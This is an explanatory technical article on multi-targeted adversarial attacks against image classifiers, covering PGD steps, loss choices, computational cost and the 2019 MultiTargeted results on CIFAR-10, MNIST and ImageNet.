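# Multi-targeted adversarial attacks on image classifiers: success and cost of trying every wrong class

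## Untargeted and targeted attacks, and how their cost is counted

An adversarial attack on an image classifier changes a picture slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gives it the wrong label. Researchers use these attacks mainly to test networks that are supposed to withstand small changes, by attacking a set of test images and counting how many the network still labels correctly. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. A multi-targeted attack tries one wrong label after another, in separate runs, and succeeds if any run does. The extra runs can fool the classifier on images that a single run misses, but they can also multiply the computation by nine for a classifier with ten classes, or by nearly a thousand for one with a thousand classes.

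Testing on random inputs would take less computation than searching for failures as an attacker does, but it misses rare ones. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, gave the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, so in practice they can't distinguish this system from one that never fails.

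### Logits, budgets and what counts as a success

A classifier takes the pixel values of an image, which software usually rescales to lie between 0 and 1, and returns one number for each class it knows. These raw scores are the logits, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has ten classes, so a CIFAR-10 classifier returns ten logits per picture. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, it returns 1,000. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to 1,

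$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

which people read as probabilities. Softmax leaves the order of the classes alone, so the prediction stays the same.

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. Its most common form limits each pixel value separately. With ε = 8/255, a usual choice for CIFAR-10, every colour value may move up or down by 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range, and all of them may move at once. Other budgets limit the overall (Euclidean) size of the change. Carlini and colleagues conceded that such limits describe real attackers badly, but defended them because they are precise enough to test against and because a network that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. In the usual "white-box" setting, the attacker also knows the whole network, including its weights, and can compute how each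 pixel affects each logit.

An attack succeeds on an image when it finds a point that lies within ε of the original, is still a valid image, and has its highest logit, by any margin, on a class other than the true one (Croce and Hein, 2020, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*).

### A step of projected gradient descent

"Is the label wrong?" has only two answers, and tiny changes to the pixels almost never flip it, so it gives the attacker no slope to follow. Attacks therefore maximise a smoother stand-in, the surrogate loss. Two are common. For a picture with true class $y$, the cross-entropy loss is

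$$L_{CE} = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j},$$

which equals $-\log p_y$ and grows as the true class loses probability. The margin loss is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit,

$$L_{margin} = -z_y + \max_{i \neq y} z_i.$$

It is positive exactly when the classifier gets the picture wrong.

The standard way to climb such a loss is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of both attacking and training robust networks. (It goes uphill, so "ascent" would be the better word, but the name has stuck.) For a per-pixel budget, each step is

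$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y)\right)\right).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the slope of the loss for each pixel. The attack keeps only the sign of each slope and moves every pixel by the same amount α in the direction that increases the loss. The projection Π then moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit, and any pixel below 0 or above 1 back into range.

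Suppose a made-up image of a cat has two pixels, with values (0.50, 0.01), and a classifier has the classes cat, dog and truck. The budget is 0.03 and the step size is 0.02. The gradient of the cat logit is (4, 6), that of the dog logit is (14, −4) and that of the truck logit is (−6, 2). We assume these gradients stay constant over such short distances.

| | Pixels | Cat (true) | Dog | Truck | Margin loss |
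|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.50, 0.01) | 2.00 | 1.65 | 0.60 | −0.35 |
| After one step | (0.52, 0.00) | 2.02 | 1.97 | 0.46 | −0.05 |
| After two steps | (0.53, 0.00) | 2.06 | 2.11 | 0.40 | +0.05 |

Dog is the wrong class with the highest logit, so the gradient of the margin loss is the dog gradient minus the cat gradient, (10, −10), and its signs are (+1, −1). The raw step gives (0.52, −0.01). Pixel values can't go below 0, so the projection raises the second value to 0.00. The classifier still predicts "cat", but by a small margin. The next raw step gives (0.54, −0.02). The first pixel is now 0.04 from its starting value, which exceeds the budget, so the projection brings it back to 0.53. The dog logit is now higher than the cat logit, so the attack has succeeded.

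The cross-entropy loss would have given the same first step. Softmax initially gives cat, dog and truck probabilities of about 0.51, 0.36 and 0.13. The cross-entropy gradient therefore lowers the cat logit with weight 0.49 and raises the dog and truck logits with weights 0.36 and 0.13. The sum is roughly (2.3, −4.1), which has the same signs as the margin loss gradient. Cross-entropy weights every wrong class by its probability, while the margin loss uses only the wrong class with the highest current logit. If two wrong classes lie in opposite directions, the two losses can move the same picture differently.

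Cross-entropy can also fail because of rounding. When the classifier is nearly certain, $p_y$ is almost 1, every weight in that blend is almost 0, and the computer rounds the gradient to exactly 0. Croce and Hein showed this on a published CIFAR-10 model, where almost all the entries of the gradient were zero and PGD made no progress. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, made the attack much more effective. In their full evaluation of the same model, an untargeted cross-entropy attack left 79.67% of the test images correctly classified, while AutoAttack left 40.22%. AutoAttack, which they proposed in the same paper and which has since become the standard test, is a sequence of four attacks. One of the four uses a loss they designed to be immune to rescaling, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). A failed untargeted run can thus be due more to the loss than to the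 network.

PGD usually begins at a random point inside the budget, and its end point can depend on where it began. A restart is a fresh run from another random point. Mądry and colleagues ran 100,000 restarts on each of a handful of images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The end points lay far apart, but their losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find significantly better points than PGD does. If that were true of every image, there would be little reason to do further runs of any kind. But all those runs maximized the same cross-entropy loss, and when an image is close to a change of label, a small difference in loss can decide whether the attack succeeds.

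### One target or every target

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, as in the example above. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class $t$ beforehand and tries to make the classifier output it, for instance by maximising the difference $z_t - z_y$. Sometimes only one kind of mistake is useful to the attacker. Carlini and colleagues mention malware detection, where the attacker needs a malicious program to be classified as harmless and gains nothing when a harmless program is classified as malicious.

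A multi-targeted attack uses targets for another purpose. The attacker would be happy with any error and picks targets only to have several directions to search in. As Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, put it, the target only guides the path, and any misclassification met on the way still counts. The name comes from Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, whose MultiTargeted attack is ordinary PGD with a new target class at each restart. The idea is older. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, already attacked every wrong class in turn and reported the easiest one as their "best case", though on ImageNet they settled for 100 random classes to save time. In a footnote they described an untargeted attack as a more efficient, and often less accurate,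 way of doing the same thing. (The term also has unrelated uses: Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, mean one generator that serves every target class, and *Multi-Targeted Adversarial Example in Evasion Attack on Deep Neural Network* (2018) is about one image that makes several models give different chosen answers.)

In the two-pixel example, a run towards "truck" starts from a difference of −1.40. The best point it can reach within the budget is (0.47, 0.00), where the difference is still −1.06, so the run fails. The run towards "dog" succeeds in two steps, so the multi-targeted attack succeeds. If the attacker tries "truck" first, all the computation in that run is wasted.

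With a perfect search, none of this would be necessary. The largest margin loss within the budget is the same whether the attacker takes the maximum over points or over classes first:

$$\max_{x'} \max_{t \neq y} (z_t - z_y) = \max_{t \neq y} \max_{x'} (z_t - z_y).$$

Running a separate search for each wrong class does not create new adversarial examples. The extra runs can find more of the existing ones only because PGD is an imperfect search, since it follows the local gradient, which may lead towards a class it can never reach.

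### Why the lower number is the better one

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after an attack. Images it misclassifies without any attack also count as errors. True robust accuracy is the share of images for which no change within the budget causes an error. An attack can only give an upper bound on it, because when the attack finds no error, either the image is safe or the search was too weak. If an attack breaks 460 of 1,000 images, true robust accuracy is at most 54% and may be much lower.

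Verifiers are programs that try to prove that no allowed change can alter the label. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi et al., 2026) defines the task class by class: an image is safe only if the worst-case difference $z_t - z_y$ stays negative for every wrong class $t$. A verifier can fail to prove that a safe image is safe, so the share of images it certifies is a lower bound on the true share. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports both upper and lower bounds for a range of networks, with limits on the Euclidean size of the change. For one small MNIST network, PGD left 50.5% of the images unbroken and the best verifier certified 49.5%, so the true share lies within a range of one percentage point. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the two numbers were 63.5% and 49%. These results don't show whether the 14.5%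 of images in between are safe, and the verifier took 49 seconds per image on average.

For most large networks, an attack gives the only available estimate of robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes the network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein re-evaluated 49 published models designed to resist attack. They measured a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases. A stronger attack finds errors more often, so it gives a lower robust accuracy. When two attacks are run on the same images with the same budget, the lower figure is always closer to the true robust accuracy, because neither can fall below it. For the same reason, adding runs can't make the estimate less accurate. If an image counts as broken as soon as any run breaks it, a further run can only lower the figure or leave it unchanged. The only drawback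 is the extra computation.

### Counting passes

The computation an attack uses is usually measured in passes through the network. A forward pass computes the logits from the pixels, and a backward pass computes the gradient of the loss with respect to all the pixels. One PGD step needs one of each. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), which compared more than a hundred attack implementations, counts every forward and backward call rather than only steps, because some attacks call the network several times per step and others include restarts within what looks like one run. Counting calls also makes results from different machines comparable.

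Croce and Hein gave each run 100 steps, or about 200 passes. In *Less Is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues measured a similar number, an average of 196 passes per image, for one untargeted run of Auto-PGD against a robust CIFAR-10 network. Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size.

Runs towards different targets cannot share this work, because a backward pass yields the gradient of a single number and each target has its own loss and soon its own altered image. With ten classes, trying every wrong one takes nine runs, or about 1,800 passes per image. With 1,000 classes, it takes 999 runs and about 200,000 passes. Over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, one untargeted run per image takes 2 million passes, and the nine targeted runs add 18 million. On ImageNet, trying every target on just 1,000 images takes nearly 200 million passes. These figures are upper limits, since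 an attack can stop working on an image as soon as it succeeds, and it can also try only the T wrong classes with the highest logits, which is known as top-T targeting.

When an untargeted run fails on an image, the evaluator can count the image as a survivor, try again from another random start, or target each wrong class in turn. Nine more untargeted restarts use as many passes as nine targeted runs, so breaking a few more images than a single untargeted run is not enough to justify the targeted runs. Whether they are worthwhile depends on how many of the surviving images they break, how many passes they use, and whether restarts would have broken the same images with the same number of passes.

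## A linear classifier, where one run per wrong class always finds the error

A linear classifier computes the logit for each class $t$ as a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, $z_t = w_t \cdot x + b_t$, where $w_t$ is the list of weights for that class. It is too simple to classify difficult photographs well, but we can work out by hand which images an attacker can make it misclassify, and so which ones a search has missed. This makes it useful for comparing restarts with targeted runs.

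### One input and three classes

Gowal and colleagues motivate their attack with a sketch of a classifier that has a single input. Here is the same situation with made-up numbers. The true class is 0, and the attacker may shift the input by any δ between −1 and 1. The two wrong classes compare with the true one as follows:

$$z_1 - z_0 = -0.6 + 0.5\,\delta, \qquad z_2 - z_0 = -0.6 - 0.8\,\delta.$$

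| Shift δ | $z_1 - z_0$ | $z_2 - z_0$ | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.10 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| −0.5 | −0.85 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| 0.5 | −0.35 | −1.00 | −0.35 |
| 1 | −0.10 | −1.40 | −0.10 |

The margin loss, the larger of the two differences, is V-shaped with its lowest point at δ = 0. An untargeted run that starts to the right of 0 moves right, because that is uphill. It ends at δ = 1 with a loss of −0.10, and the classifier is still correct. A run that starts to the left ends at δ = −1 with a loss of +0.20, which is an error. The step size makes no difference, because every uphill step leads away from 0. With a random starting point, the attack succeeds half the time.

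The multi-targeted attack runs once for each wrong class. Each run maximises a linear function of δ, so its starting point doesn't affect where it ends. The run towards class 1 always ends at δ = 1, where it fails, and the run towards class 2 always ends at δ = −1, where it succeeds, so the two runs together always find the error. Two untargeted restarts take the same amount of compute but find it 75% of the time, because both end at δ = 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

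In general, if a single run succeeds with probability $p$ and the starting points are independent, then $k$ restarts succeed with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Gowal and colleagues also describe a harder case, in which two restarts succeed only 25% of the time, so $p \approx 0.134$. The differences $-0.20 + 0.07\,\delta$ for class 1 and $-1.13 - 1.20\,\delta$ for class 2 give this value. The bottom of the V is now at δ ≈ −0.73, so only a start in the leftmost 13.4% of the range leads to the error.

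| Chance of success per run | Two restarts | Nine restarts | Restarts needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 99.8% | 5 |
| 0.134 | 25% | 73% | 21 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 9% | 299 |

If one start in a hundred leads to the error, nine restarts will nearly always miss it.

The harsher case also shows how an attacker can fail by trying only the most promising classes. On the unchanged input, the logit of class 1 is only 0.20 below that of the true class, while the logit of class 2 is 1.13 below. An attacker who ranks the classes by logit and tries only the first will therefore target class 1, for which the attack can't succeed.

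These failures are specific to the margin loss. The cross-entropy loss does better here because it depends on both wrong classes at once. In the first example its lowest point is at δ ≈ 0.36 instead of 0, so 68% of starts lead to the error. In the harsher example all starts do, because the steep slope of class 2 outweighs the shallow slope of class 1 everywhere. The cross-entropy loss has a different weakness, described below.

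### A million random classifiers

Gowal and colleagues drew a million random classifiers to see how often this happens when the numbers aren't hand-picked. Each had one input, set to 0, which an attack could shift by up to 1 in either direction. They drew the weights and constants uniformly between −1 and 1 and took the class with the highest logit at 0 as the true class. They scored the attacks only on cases in which some allowed shift causes an error.

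With three classes and two restarts, ordinary PGD found the error 96.16% of the time, while one run per wrong class found it every time. PGD succeeded 92.39% of the time when only one wrong class was reachable and never failed when both were. In the second case, either the two classes win at opposite ends of the range, so both directions lead to an error, or they win at the same end, and the margin loss rises towards that end from every start. The 96.16% and 92.39% success rates imply that about half of the attackable cases had a single reachable class.

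With more classes, and as many restarts as wrong classes, PGD again did worse when fewer classes were reachable. Gowal and colleagues call a small number of reachable classes the hallmark of a good classifier. If they are right, restarts are least reliable on good classifiers, which are the networks people most want to test.

An experiment with one input may still overstate the benefit of restarts, because a random start can land anywhere in the range. In a picture, random shifts to the many inputs mostly cancel. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), an early paper on why small changes fool classifiers, shows that if $n$ inputs have weights of average size $m$, an attacker who moves each by ε in the right direction raises the weighted sum by $\varepsilon m n$. If the weights are all of size $m$, a uniformly random start typically changes the sum by only about $\varepsilon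 m \sqrt{n/3}$, which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{3n}$. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so the factor is 96. Two random starts therefore begin with nearly the same logit differences, and usually with the same wrong class in front. For a linear classifier on pictures, $p$ will tend to be close to 0 or 1, and restarts don't help much in either case. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) also reports only marginal gains from random restarts on real networks, though curvature may play a part there.

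### Why the targeted runs cannot miss

The guarantee follows from a few lines of algebra. Write $d_t$ for the difference $z_t - z_y$ between wrong class $t$ and true class $y$. For a linear classifier, a change δ to the image gives

$$d_t(\delta) = d_t(0) + (w_t - w_y)\cdot\delta.$$

Take a per-pixel budget first. Pixel $i$ contributes $(w_{t,i} - w_{y,i})\,\delta_i$ to the sum, and since $\delta_i$ lies between −ε and ε, it can add at most $\varepsilon\,|w_{t,i} - w_{y,i}|$. It adds exactly that when it moves by the full ε in the direction of the sign of $w_{t,i} - w_{y,i}$. The pixels don't interfere with each other, so they can all do this at once, and the highest value of the difference is

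$$\max_\delta d_t(\delta) = z_t - z_y + \varepsilon\,\lVert w_t - w_y\rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. Class $t$ is reachable exactly when this number is positive.

PGD finds this maximum. The gradient of $d_t$ is $w_t - w_y$ at every point, so each signed step moves every pixel in the right direction until it reaches its limit. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, eight steps are enough from any starting point.

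By the identity in the previous section, the largest margin loss within the budget is the largest of these maxima, so one of the targeted runs must end at it. If that loss is positive, the run has found an error. Otherwise, no perturbation within the budget causes one.

An untargeted run lacks this guarantee because the margin loss is the maximum of several linear functions, which makes it convex, like the V in the example. A convex function can have several separate peaks at the corners of the allowed region, and gradient ascent stops at whichever one it reaches first.

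Geometrically, a wrong class is reachable if its border with the right class lies within the budget. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes the region in which a linear classifier gives the right label as a convex polyhedron whose flat faces are borders with wrong classes. With a per-pixel limit, the distance to the border with class $t$ is the logit gap $z_y - z_t$ divided by $\lVert w_t - w_y\rVert_1$. In the first example, the distance is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for class 1, which is beyond the budget of 1, and 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for class 2, which is within it. The nearest border does not always belong to the wrong class with the highest logit, and *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) uses a similar ratio to choose targets for real networks.

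Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) solves this version exactly by limiting each pixel's change to the room it has. In the cat picture of the previous section, the gradient of the dog difference was (10, −10), the starting value was −0.35 and the budget was 0.03. The simple formula gives −0.35 + 0.03 × 20 = +0.25. But the second pixel started at 0.01 and could fall by only 0.01, so the true maximum is −0.35 + 0.30 + 0.10 = +0.05, the value that PGD reached. If the dog logit had started 0.10 lower, the true maximum would have been −0.05, but the simple formula would have given +0.15, wrongly indicating that the dog class was reachable.

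For a linear classifier, one formula per wrong class determines whether an adversarial example exists, so no attack is needed. The result is useful for what it suggests about networks that are nearly linear.

### What the theorem covers

Gowal and colleagues state their theorem for any linear model and any convex set of allowed changes. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. They claim that with at least one run per wrong class, their attack is stronger than PGD with the margin or cross-entropy loss and always finds an optimal attack, which they define as a point where no allowed change gives a higher surrogate loss.

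For the margin loss the claim is correct, apart from "stronger", which should be "at least as strong", since PGD sometimes succeeds every time too. For the cross-entropy loss the second half is false. Take two inputs that may each move between −1 and 1, with

$$d_1 = -0.5 + \delta_1 - 0.1\,\delta_2, \qquad d_2 = -0.5 + \delta_2 - 0.1\,\delta_1.$$

The run towards class 1 ends at (1, −1), where class 1 is 0.6 ahead of the true class and class 2 is 1.6 behind. The cross-entropy there is $\log(1 + e^{0.6} + e^{-1.6}) \approx 1.11$, and by symmetry it is the same where the run towards class 2 ends. Neither run ends at (1, 1), where both wrong classes are ahead by 0.4 and the cross-entropy is 1.38. The targeted runs therefore find the largest margin but not the largest cross-entropy.

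This doesn't affect measured robust accuracy, because the classifier gets all three points wrong. It would matter if the goal were to find the point of highest cross-entropy, for example to train a network on it.

The reverse mismatch is worse, because the point of highest cross-entropy is then not an error. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a linear classifier with two inputs and three classes, whose logits are $(-x_2, -x_1, x_1)$. The image is (0, −1), the true class is the first, and the change may have a Euclidean length of up to 0.8. The cross-entropy is highest when the whole change goes into the second input, which moves the image to (0, −0.2). The logits there are (0.2, 0, 0), so the classifier is still right. A targeted run splits the change equally between the two inputs and finds an error, with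 logits of about 0.43 for the true class and 0.57 for the target. The cross-entropy is 0.97 at the first point and 0.92 at the error.

More restarts won't reliably fix this, since even a perfect search for the highest cross-entropy ends at a point that isn't an error. An attack that checks every step may still cross an error on the way, but errors fill less than 5% of the allowed disc. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class, so maximizing it can spread probability over many wrong classes, while an error needs only one wrong class to be more probable than the true one. Robey and colleagues give a simple illustration, shown here with ten classes. If the true class has a probability of 0.11 and no other class has more than 0.10, the label is right and the cross-entropy is 2.21. If the true class has 0.49 and one wrong class has 0.51, the label is wrong but the cross-entropy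 is only 0.71.

Moving every pixel by the sign of its gradient reaches the best point within a per-pixel budget but can miss the best point within a Euclidean one. Suppose the weight difference is (4, 1) and the Euclidean budget is 1. Signed steps with projection settle where both inputs have moved equally, which raises the logit difference by 3.54. The best change points along (4, 1) and raises it by 4.12. An attacker with a Euclidean budget therefore has to follow the gradient, not just its signs, or the guarantee fails even on a linear classifier.

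### Where the guarantee ends

The proof needs the allowed changes to form a convex set. Per-pixel and Euclidean limits give convex sets. A limit on the number of pixels that may change does not, because if only one pixel may change, one allowed image can change the first pixel and another the second, but the image halfway between them changes both. In an appendix, Gowal and colleagues draw two examples with two inputs, three classes and a non-convex set. In the first, the untargeted attack reaches the worst corner from more starting points than the targeted runs do. In the second, they shift the image slightly, and the targeted runs do better.

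A gap in a one-dimensional range has the same effect. Suppose the shift $\delta$ must lie between −1 and −0.5 or between 0.5 and 1, the steps are too short to jump the gap, and the differences are $-0.95 + \delta$ for class 1 and $-0.95 - \delta$ for class 2. The classifier then outputs class 1 only near the right end and class 2 only near the left end. An untargeted run always climbs towards the nearer end and succeeds. A run towards class 1 that starts on the left moves right and stops at the gap. The two targeted runs together succeed about 80% of the time, counting starts that are already misclassified.

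It's just as easy to construct an example that favours targeted runs. With the differences of the first example, and allowed shifts from −1 to 0.5 and from 0.9 to 1, two untargeted restarts succeed 86% of the time and the two targeted runs succeed 95% of the time.

Neural networks are not linear, so curvature matters more in practice. Gowal and colleagues extend their theorem to any network that is exactly linear throughout the budget around an image, and note that the argument also works if every logit difference is strictly monotonic. It is not enough for the logits of all allowed images to form a convex set, although they suggest it is. For example, a classifier with two classes and one input can have a constant true-class logit and a logit difference with two humps, peaking at −0.1 and +0.2. Its possible logits fill a straight line segment, which is convex, yet a run that starts on the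 slope of the lower hump stops at its top and misses the error.

Robey and colleagues prove that for any classifier, linear or not, the largest margin over all wrong classes and all allowed changes is positive exactly when an error exists. But the proof assumes that the best point for each class has been found. Linearity lets PGD find it. Without linearity, each targeted run can stop at a local peak, as an untargeted run can, and may need restarts. No quick method is likely to remove this difficulty in general, because verifying even simple properties of networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged, is NP-complete, as the paper on the verifier *Reluplex* (2017) points out.

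The evidence on how far real networks depart from linearity is mixed. A ReLU network is made of many linear pieces. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version lie on different pieces, and that the adversarial direction crosses more pieces than a random one. That rules out exact linearity, but the slope may change very little from one piece to the next. Melamed and colleagues argue that the slope changes little over the distances typical of adversarial attacks, and prove a version of this for two-layer networks under restrictive assumptions about the data.

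Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the curvature of the border between the true class and wrong classes for CIFAR-10 networks. At every point they examined, the border curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. It curved more in the directions that adversarial attacks use than in random ones. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, made the borders distinctly flatter, and so closer to the perfectly flat borders of a linear classifier, the case that the theorem covers. However, a border can be flat even if the logits don't rise evenly on the way to it. If flatness is a fair guide, one run per wrong class should work best on networks trained to resist attack. Gowal and colleagues found it stronger than ordinary PGD on such networks for CIFAR-10, but not on the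 larger ones they tested for MNIST.

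## The 2019 MultiTargeted attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner attacked every wrong class by searching for the smallest change that makes the network output it, without limiting the size of that change. They averaged the results over the test images for each image's easiest class, a random class and its hardest class. On their CIFAR-10 network, the largest change to any colour value averaged 0.0092 (about 2.3 of the 255 steps) for the easiest class, 0.013 (about 3.3) for a random class and 0.019 (about 4.8) for the hardest. The choice of target mattered more on ImageNet, where the hardest class needed a change about seven times as large, in Euclidean size, as the easiest.

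These networks had no defence. On average, even the hardest CIFAR-10 class could be reached with a perturbation well below the usual budget of 8/255, so an attacker with that budget could succeed with almost any target. The choice of target becomes important once training has made most wrong classes unreachable within the budget.

Carlini and Wagner left untargeted versions of their attacks out of the paper, so they did not measure how much accuracy an untargeted attack loses compared with trying every target. Their own search took a lot of computation. When they compared loss functions, they ran 20 rounds of 10,000 steps per target, which for nine targets comes to 1.8 million gradient evaluations per image, or 3.6 million forward and backward passes.

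Two DeepMind papers from 2019 reported results for both untargeted and targeted attacks. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) attacked their most robust CIFAR-10 network. Untargeted PGD left 61.10% of the images correctly classified, while 20 restarts of 200 steps towards every wrong class left 56.30%. They noted that the targeted attack also used more computation, so the 4.8-point gap combines the effects of the targets and the extra computation. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) found smaller gaps of 1.0 and 1.9 points on two CIFAR-10 networks they had trained to behave almost linearly around each image. Later that year, Gowal and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack with equal computation.

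### The algorithm

MultiTargeted starts from a list of targets, normally all the classes except the true class $y$. Each restart then goes as follows:

1. Take the next class $t$ on the list, going back to the top after the last one.
2. Set the loss to $z_t - z_y$.
3. Reset the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps) and pick a random starting point within the budget.
4. Take $K$ steps uphill, projecting back into the budget after each one.
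5. After every step, check the label. If it is wrong, keep that image as the adversarial example.

MultiTargeted's loss compares the target's logit only with the true class's logit, because the attack's last step accepts any wrong label, including a third class that overtakes both. Carlini and Wagner wanted the network to output the target itself, so their loss compared the target's logit with the highest of all the other logits.

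In top-$T$ targeting, Gowal and colleagues target only the $T$ wrong classes with the highest logits.

The paper also describes a combined attack, PGD+MT, which adds the ordinary margin loss to the list of targeted losses. On a ten-class problem, it cycles through ten losses instead of nine and uses about 11% more computation. It includes the margin loss because an untargeted run sometimes finds errors that the targeted runs miss, as in the examples with gaps in the allowed range.

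### Matching the computation

Each extra target needs its own restarts, so Gowal and colleagues gave PGD more restarts to compensate. They required that

$$K_1 \times N_r = K_2 \times N_i \times T,$$

where PGD takes $K_1$ steps from each of $N_r$ starting points, and MultiTargeted takes $K_2$ steps from each of $N_i$ starting points for each of $T$ targets. In the main CIFAR-10 comparison, MultiTargeted took 1,000 steps from 20 starting points for each of nine classes, which is 1,000 × 20 × 9 = 180,000 gradient evaluations per image. PGD took 1,000 steps from 180 starting points, which is also 180,000.

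The attack takes 360,000 passes per image, 200 times as many as nine runs of 100 steps. Without early stopping, the 10,000 test images would take 3.6 billion passes. On MNIST, the attack used ten times as many restarts, or 1.8 million gradient evaluations per image.

They tuned PGD more carefully than their own attack. For PGD, they searched over optimisers, step sizes and losses and reported the variant that fooled the classifier on the most images. For MultiTargeted, they always used Adam, an optimiser that scales each pixel's step by the recent history of its gradient, with a step size of 0.1 that falls to 0.01 halfway through the run and to 0.001 after three quarters. The search for PGD included this schedule, so a badly tuned baseline is unlikely to explain any advantage of MultiTargeted.

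Tuning an attack can lower accuracy more than adding targets does. One of the CIFAR-10 networks was trained with TRADES, a method that balances accuracy on unaltered images against robustness. On that network's public leaderboard, which ranks attacks by how far they lower its accuracy, a run of 1,000 signed gradient steps had reduced accuracy to 56.53%. Gowal and colleagues spread 1,000 steps over 20 starting points, tuned the other settings, and reduced it to 54.05%. This drop of roughly 2.5 points is about four times what they later gained from the targets.

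### Results on the leaderboard networks

Besides the TRADES network, they attacked two networks that Mądry's group had trained on attacked images, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. The table gives the robust accuracy after each attack. The "combined" column counts an image as broken if any of the three attacks broke it.

| Network | Budget | PGD | MultiTargeted | PGD+MT | Combined | Best earlier attack |
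|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% | 44.03% | 44.51% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.07% | 53.05% | 53.44% |
| Mądry, MNIST | 0.3 | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.36% | 88.18% | 88.42% |

Each test set has 10,000 images, so one image is 0.01 percentage points. With the same number of gradient evaluations, MultiTargeted broke 46 more images than PGD on Mądry's CIFAR-10 network and 63 more on the TRADES network. PGD had left 4,451 and 5,370 images unbroken, so the net gain was about 1% of those images. Combining all three attacks broke only two more images than MultiTargeted alone on each CIFAR-10 network.

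The gain is small, but getting one with restarts took much more computation. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, a tuned PGD attack with 20 steps and 10 restarts brought robust accuracy down to 45.18%. Using 900 times as many gradient evaluations lowered it by another 0.67 points, while switching from restarts to targets lowered it by 0.46 points with no extra computation.

On MNIST, Gowal and colleagues' own tuned PGD broke 22 more images than MultiTargeted, which on its own broke one fewer than the best earlier attack. In their abstract, they credit MultiTargeted with first place on the MNIST leaderboard at 88.36%, but the table shows that this is the score of PGD+MT.

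### How many targets are enough

Gowal and colleagues then varied the number of targets $T$ on four CIFAR-10 networks. These were one of Mądry's, the TRADES network, a much deeper network that Uesato and colleagues had trained with extra unlabelled images, and one of Gowal's own. Each target got 20 restarts of 200 steps, and PGD got the same total number of steps. MultiTargeted was stronger than PGD on all four networks, and with only two targets it was already much stronger on every network except Mądry's. Two targets take 8,000 gradient evaluations per image, and all nine take 36,000.

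PGD hardly improved as $T$ grew, although each increase gave it 20 more restarts. Gowal and colleagues think that some test images resemble the harder one-input example, in which only a small part of the range leads to the error. They also report that MultiTargeted with one restart per class, nine runs in all, was stronger than PGD with hundreds of restarts. The 180,000 evaluations in the main comparison therefore look excessive, since most of the benefit comes from trying each class once, and further restarts or longer runs add little.

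More restarts can also stop helping for a reason unrelated to targets. Addepalli and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, ran PGD with 1,000 restarts of 50 steps on one of their CIFAR-10 networks, which left 55.37% of the images unbroken. A single untargeted 100-step run of GAMA, an attack built on a margin loss, left 51.40%, and the multi-targeted version with five restarts left 50.90%. In this case, most of the improvement came from using a better untargeted attack, and adding targets and restarts contributed half a percentage point.

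On ImageNet, trying all 999 wrong classes with 20 restarts of 200 steps would take about 4 million gradient evaluations per image. Gowal and colleagues therefore tried only the top few classes. They attacked three networks with a budget of 16/255, and MultiTargeted beat PGD on all three from $T = 2$ upwards.

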